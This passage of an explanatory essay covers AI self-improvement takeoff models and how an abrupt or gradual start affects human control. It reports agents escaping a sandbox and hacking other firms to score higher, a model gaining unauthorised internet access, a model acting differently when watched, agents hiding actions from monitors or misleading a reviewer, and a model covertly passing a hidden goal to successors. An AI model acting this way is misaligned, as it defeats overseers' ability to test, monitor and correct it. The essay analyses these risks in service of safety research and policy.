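- The returns to research are how much progress additional effort brings as ideas get harder to find.
- The distance to the limits is how much more efficient software could ever become.
- The returns to parallel labour are how much it helps to have more AI researchers working at once.

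Origin matters most for the first of these. Suppose full automation makes research eight times as fast as it would be with people alone. Without useful precursors, the pace rises eightfold at once. If precursors have already doubled the pace, full automation raises it another fourfold. Research reaches the same speed in both cases, but in the second, some of the easy improvements have already been made, which leaves less for the fully automated laboratory to find.

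The third input limits the whole process. If software can become only 100 times as efficient, growth stops after fewer than seven doublings, even if each doubling is faster than the last. An explosion that starts after precursors have already made software ten times as efficient has only a little over three doublings left.

These two papers aren't independent evidence. According to Davidson and Houlden, both rely heavily on the same estimates, which Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. If those estimates are too optimistic about the returns to research, both papers probably are too.

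The result is also very sensitive to the returns when λ and β are close. If λ is 0.5, the growth rate rises by 41% over ten doublings of A when β is 0.45, but falls by 29% when β is 0.55. Nobody can measure β precisely enough to distinguish these cases, and Ord warns that near the boundary between them it will be extremely hard to predict what happens next. Cunningham and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to work out whether today's loop sustains itself.

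*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops that extend beyond software. In the first, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, as when better software helps engineers design chips. In the second, higher economic output pays for more research. Growth in the model becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

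In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research, together with only 5% automation in other sectors, led to a singularity within six years. This suggests that an explosion doesn't have to come from software research alone. Small contributions elsewhere, such as in chip design, could offset some of the diminishing returns in software.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal singularity, in which growth becomes infinite, and he treats the six-year mark as a point by which something outside the model must take over. If rounds of improvement have a minimum length, as he expects, growth would settle at some high rate before then. The simulation is better evidence that growth could speed up a great deal within a few years than that it would keep speeding up.

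### Would experiments, chips and training time hold it back?

The most common objection to these estimates is that experiments also limit the speed of research. Most ideas for improving AI fail, so researchers have to test them, and tests take chips and time. If a laboratory suddenly had a hundred times as many researchers, they would wait a long time to use its computers. The new researchers would be AIs that also run on chips, which might leave fewer for experiments.

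How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. At one extreme, every researcher needs a fixed number of chips, and if all the chips are already busy, more researchers add nothing. At the other, a researcher with enough time to think doesn't need experiments at all. A middle case is:

research effort = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If labour rises to 101 times its old level and computing power for experiments stays the same, effort rises about tenfold. With λ at 0.5, progress is then only 3.2 times as fast, compared with 10 times in the model without experiments. The first machine's origin therefore affects the speed of takeoff less than in that model, because the shortage of chips limits how much an abrupt jump in labour speeds up progress.

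The shortage could also make growth slow down after the jump instead of speeding up. In the earlier example with β at 0.3, each doubling of A raised the growth rate by 15%. In the middle case, each doubling lowers it by about 3%, because labour doubles but the number of experiments doesn't.

One reply is that better software also lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model, they can train twice as many test models. In the formula, both labour and experiments then double when A doubles, so effort doubles too, and the growth rate rises by 15% again. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much of the efficiency gain applies to experiments. All of it would apply if small tests were always a good guide to how a method works in a large model. But some methods prove useful only in large training runs, so the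 gain probably applies only in part.

In a second reply, Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their model if machines take over tasks fast enough. A task that only people can do holds up everything else until a machine can do it, and then the next such task becomes the bottleneck. If machines take over these tasks quickly, none of them holds up progress for long.

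The condition that automation is fast enough is hard to meet. Choosing research problems has been harder to automate than writing code, and some delays don't come from a lack of ability. Thorstad lists the steps in making more hardware, including mining materials, building factories and generating energy. He accepts that we may be able to speed these up, but not that all of them could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. The reply works best for tasks done on a computer, such as planning an experiment or reading its results.

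Training time is a separate constraint, because more chips don't always shorten a training run. Eth and Davidson considered AI that makes each new model faster to train, so that the generation time keeps falling. They don't claim that this could go on indefinitely, and Ord expects training time to reach some minimum. A laboratory could make other improvements during a long run, for example by changing the harness of its current model, but Ord expects those improvements to run out soonest.

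How the first machine arises affects how tight these constraints are. If precursors have been useful for years, companies will have had a reason to order chips and build power stations before machines take over most of the research. A machine that arrives abruptly has to use existing hardware, because nobody has had time to build more. A gradual start could therefore mean a smaller initial jump but more chips to sustain the growth that follows.

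Even if these constraints kept growth from accelerating, takeoff could be fast by human standards. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times as fast but never any faster, so that each year brings a decade of progress.

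## How does its origin affect people's ability to control it?

If AI research runs ten times as fast, people have a tenth of the time to find and correct the mistakes in each new system. Whether they can do so in time depends partly on how the first powerful self-improving machine comes about.

The first self-improving machine has few useful precursors if it arises abruptly. If it arises gradually, successive models do more and more AI research until one does nearly all of it.

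| | Abrupt origin | Gradual origin |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the machine's goals? | The people who build it | People at first, then increasingly the earlier machines |
| What earlier systems can people learn from? | A few weak ones | Many, including some that are nearly as capable |
| Who notices the start? | The builders, and perhaps nobody else | Many people see the trend, but nobody sees a starting point |
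| How many developers have such a machine? | Probably one | Probably several, within months of each other |

People don't fully control a machine's goals even when they build it themselves. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, for example, would pursue a badly written goal just as it would a well-written one. Engineers can influence a large trained model's goals only through the data and rewards they choose, and if the first self-improving machine arises gradually, earlier models produce some of both.

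An older worry applies to both origins. According to the magazine Foom, various researchers have argued that an intelligence explosion might not preserve a system's values, even as the system gets far better at solving problems. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told the magazine that current work on self-improving AI is "unconscionable". Mingchen Zhuge, who helped organise a 2026 workshop on the subject, answered that the work is at an early stage and that research on its safety would be welcome. The early stage is more reassuring if the origin is gradual, because today's weak systems would then resemble the powerful ones to come. If there is a sharp threshold, researchers may learn little from today's systems about a machine just above it.

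The number of developers with self-improving machines could also change after the first one appears. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, so both countries might have self-improving machines within a year of each other. But Ord warns that self-improvement would widen the gap in ability between the leader and a rival a few months behind, so a gradual origin could still end with one developer far ahead.

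### What can people learn from precursors?

A weak machine can fail in ways that people survive and learn from. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training. In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws called such behaviour "a warning shot to us all".

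Precursors also give developers practice. OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their own restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, although METR and Redwood hadn't checked the repairs. If the first agents to run on OpenAI's systems had been far more capable, they might have found these weaknesses before any person did.

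But precursors become less informative if they behave differently when people are watching. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes the safety tests of OpenAI's Astra model. About half the time, Astra could tell it was in a test. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when the testers told it someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

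Ord adds that self-improvement could make each release so much more capable than the last that society never learns from the harm done by models of intermediate power. Suppose a company releases a model every three months. If progress becomes ten times as fast, each release will bring two and a half years of progress at the old pace. The company could keep the jumps small by releasing models ten times as often, but then people would have about nine days to study each one before the next arrived. So even though a gradual origin provides many precursors early on, it may provide few useful ones near the end, when they matter most.

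### Can precursors do some of the safety research?

People might keep up better if AI also sped up research on alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. Ord thinks self-improvement would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) asks whether models can help alignment researchers as much as they help to develop their own successors. Agents in the study did well on a single problem with a clear score.

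*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a broader test, in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten common failures out of small open models. The failures included deception, unsupported claims, and sycophancy, or giving in to a user's false belief. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, repeating the same steps.

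1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and a table of the scores so far, then proposes a training method.
2. It writes a short paper on the method before it sees any results.
3. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the small model for about half an hour on one chip.
5. A separate program scores the model on tests whose questions the agent has never seen.

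A method didn't count if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The agents found methods that worked for all ten failures. By Anthropic's figures, the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. They also improved results on a test the agents hadn't been optimising for, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

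For comparison, 28 human researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could see their scores and try again while the people couldn't. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck probably raised it. The size of their lead also depends on which human ideas they are compared with. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six researchers' ideas closed an average of 20%. But Anthropic says Claude's best method there did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

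The results suggest that agents can search through methods cheaply once people have decided what to measure. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150. Starting the agents with a human idea didn't improve their results, although all the agents had already read the human research literature.

Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to a machine preparing its own successor. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. However, the score came from the same automated audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve on, and it covered only the ten failures. Sonnet 5 was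 also just two points behind Opus 4.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the result provides little evidence about whether a model could align a far more capable one.

Safety research may also fall behind because some failures take longer to observe. In 48 hours, an agent has time for at most 96 half-hour training runs, but it couldn't finish even one test for a failure that appeared only after a model had worked on a task for three days. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. If nobody has noticed a failure, there is no test for it, so the agents have nothing to improve.

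### How a flaw can outlive its cause

A long line of precursors could do harm through failures nobody has noticed. In 1984, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how a flaw could survive in a line of compilers even if nobody could find it in their source code. The method has four steps.

1. Change the compiler so that whenever it translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password.
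2. Change it again so that whenever it translates a compiler, it adds both of these changes to the result.
3. Translate this altered compiler and install it.
4. Delete the changes from the source code.

The installed compiler is still compromised, even though its source code is now clean. When a programmer uses it to compile the clean code, it produces another compromised compiler, which will do the same to the next version. Reading the source code, however carefully, won't reveal the flaw, because the flaw is in the compiler that translates it.

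A model that helps to train its successor is in a similar position to the compiler. If it has a hidden goal, and its job is to write training examples and grade the successor's answers, it could favour answers that fit the goal by a margin too small to notice in a single example. Engineers could check every line of the training code and find nothing wrong. Ord says one of the dangers of self-improvement is that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all the AIs that come after it.

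The comparison with Thompson's compiler probably makes inheritance look too reliable. The compiler copies the flaw exactly, while training is noisy and could weaken or erase a hidden goal. If each generation had a 90% chance of passing a flaw on, the flaw would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten generations. If each had a 99% chance, that would rise to about 90%. An accidental quirk might be closer to the first case, and a goal that every model actively tried to pass on might be closer to the second.

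Programmers can defend against Thompson's trick by translating the clean source code with an unrelated compiler that is unlikely to contain the same flaw. Developers could similarly have a model from another company check the training data. This would be better than having a model check its own work, but weaker than the compiler defence, since different companies' models learn from much of the same text and may share some faults.

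In the August study, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted an old method in the hope of a lucky score, but eight tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. The monitor ran on the same model as the agents, so it could have missed any cheating that this model tends not to recognise. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its written reasoning. It warns that future models might not.

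A first self-improving machine that arises abruptly could pass its own flaws to everything it builds, even though it has no earlier self-improving machines to inherit flaws from. People would also have had less practice at finding such flaws.

People may also understand each system less as machines do more of the work. The agents in the August study produced more methods than anyone could check by repeating the experiments, and their methods got more complicated over each run. The agents had to write short papers partly for this reason. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even after automating the process. It also recommends tools for detecting agents that seriously misuse a company's computing power.

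A developer that followed the first recommendation would sometimes have to wait for its staff to catch up with its machines. A long line of precursors is therefore safer only if the developer is willing to give up some of the speed they provide. Otherwise, an earlier machine could choose the methods used to build the last one, and nobody would understand how that last machine was trained.

### When would a developer say it had started?

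AI companies' safety frameworks set levels of ability at which the company should take extra precautions. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be OpenAI producing new generations of models five times as fast as in 2024 for several months.

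Anthropic's 2025 policy set its lower level at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and its higher level at the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically.

A gradual start could pass unnoticed under either framework. If each new model speeds up research by 5%, no single release will stand out, but fifteen of them will double the pace. OpenAI's fixed comparison with 2024 helps because it shows how small gains add up, which a comparison with the previous month could miss. However, it gets harder every year to estimate how fast researchers would work without AI, since no leading laboratory works that way any more. METR's wide range for Anthropic's speed-up shows how uncertain such estimates are.

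OpenAI's test of pace would also produce its result late. If each generation takes four weeks instead of twenty, the company will have built three generations during the three months it waits to see whether the pace holds. That is more than a year of progress at the 2024 pace, and any flaw in the first model could have spread to the next two.

Competition gives companies a reason to decide that they haven't reached a level. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Employees may notice a problem before it shows up in official measurements. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column, says that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones.

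### The pauses of 2026

A gradual origin gives people many chances to slow down, but several developers might have to do so together. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, loosely modelled on agreements to control nuclear missiles. It said the leading laboratories would all need to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine.

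In late July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that AI research could speed up beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. One copy lists 1,171 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, but they didn't ask for an immediate pause. The tools would be for use if a slowdown became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

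Companies have paused training on their own, but only briefly. OpenAI stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. In September it paused training of its most capable models again, because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after blocking internet access and tightening its security, according to The Straits Times.

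On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed a five-part law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One part, a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that Anthropic had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards.

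Amodei compared the waiting period to a control rod in a reactor, but it would slow the loop less than one might expect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in a takeoff model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

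Besides the delay itself, a waiting period gives people time to inspect a model before it can influence its successor, while they could still stop a flaw from spreading. How much this helps depends on whether they can find the flaw in 60 days and on what the model does in the meantime.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that it doesn't apply to work on alignment, security and safety. This exemption makes sense if the danger is speed, since it lets safety research get ahead, but it is harder to defend if the danger is a hidden goal, because a model that works on its successor's alignment is well placed to pass that goal on.

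Outsiders also can't easily check any of these measures. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining, and that the company decides what counts as safety work. Amodei wants the law to require each company to host outside evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports this but says that companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

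According to a Ya Libnan column, the United States had passed no new law on the subject by early December and had no real way to enforce a slowdown. The column quotes White House adviser David Sacks, who called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't.

It is also unclear how long a slowdown would have to last. Amodei considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and thinks careful development can make the risks very small. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks reducing the risks that far would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

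ChinaTalk is more hopeful about what one country could do alone. It estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 or 14 months behind American ones, about twice the present gap, if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would therefore have less to copy and would probably slow down somewhat too. Limits on computing power or automated research would reduce the United States' lead, but ChinaTalk doesn't expect them to eliminate it.
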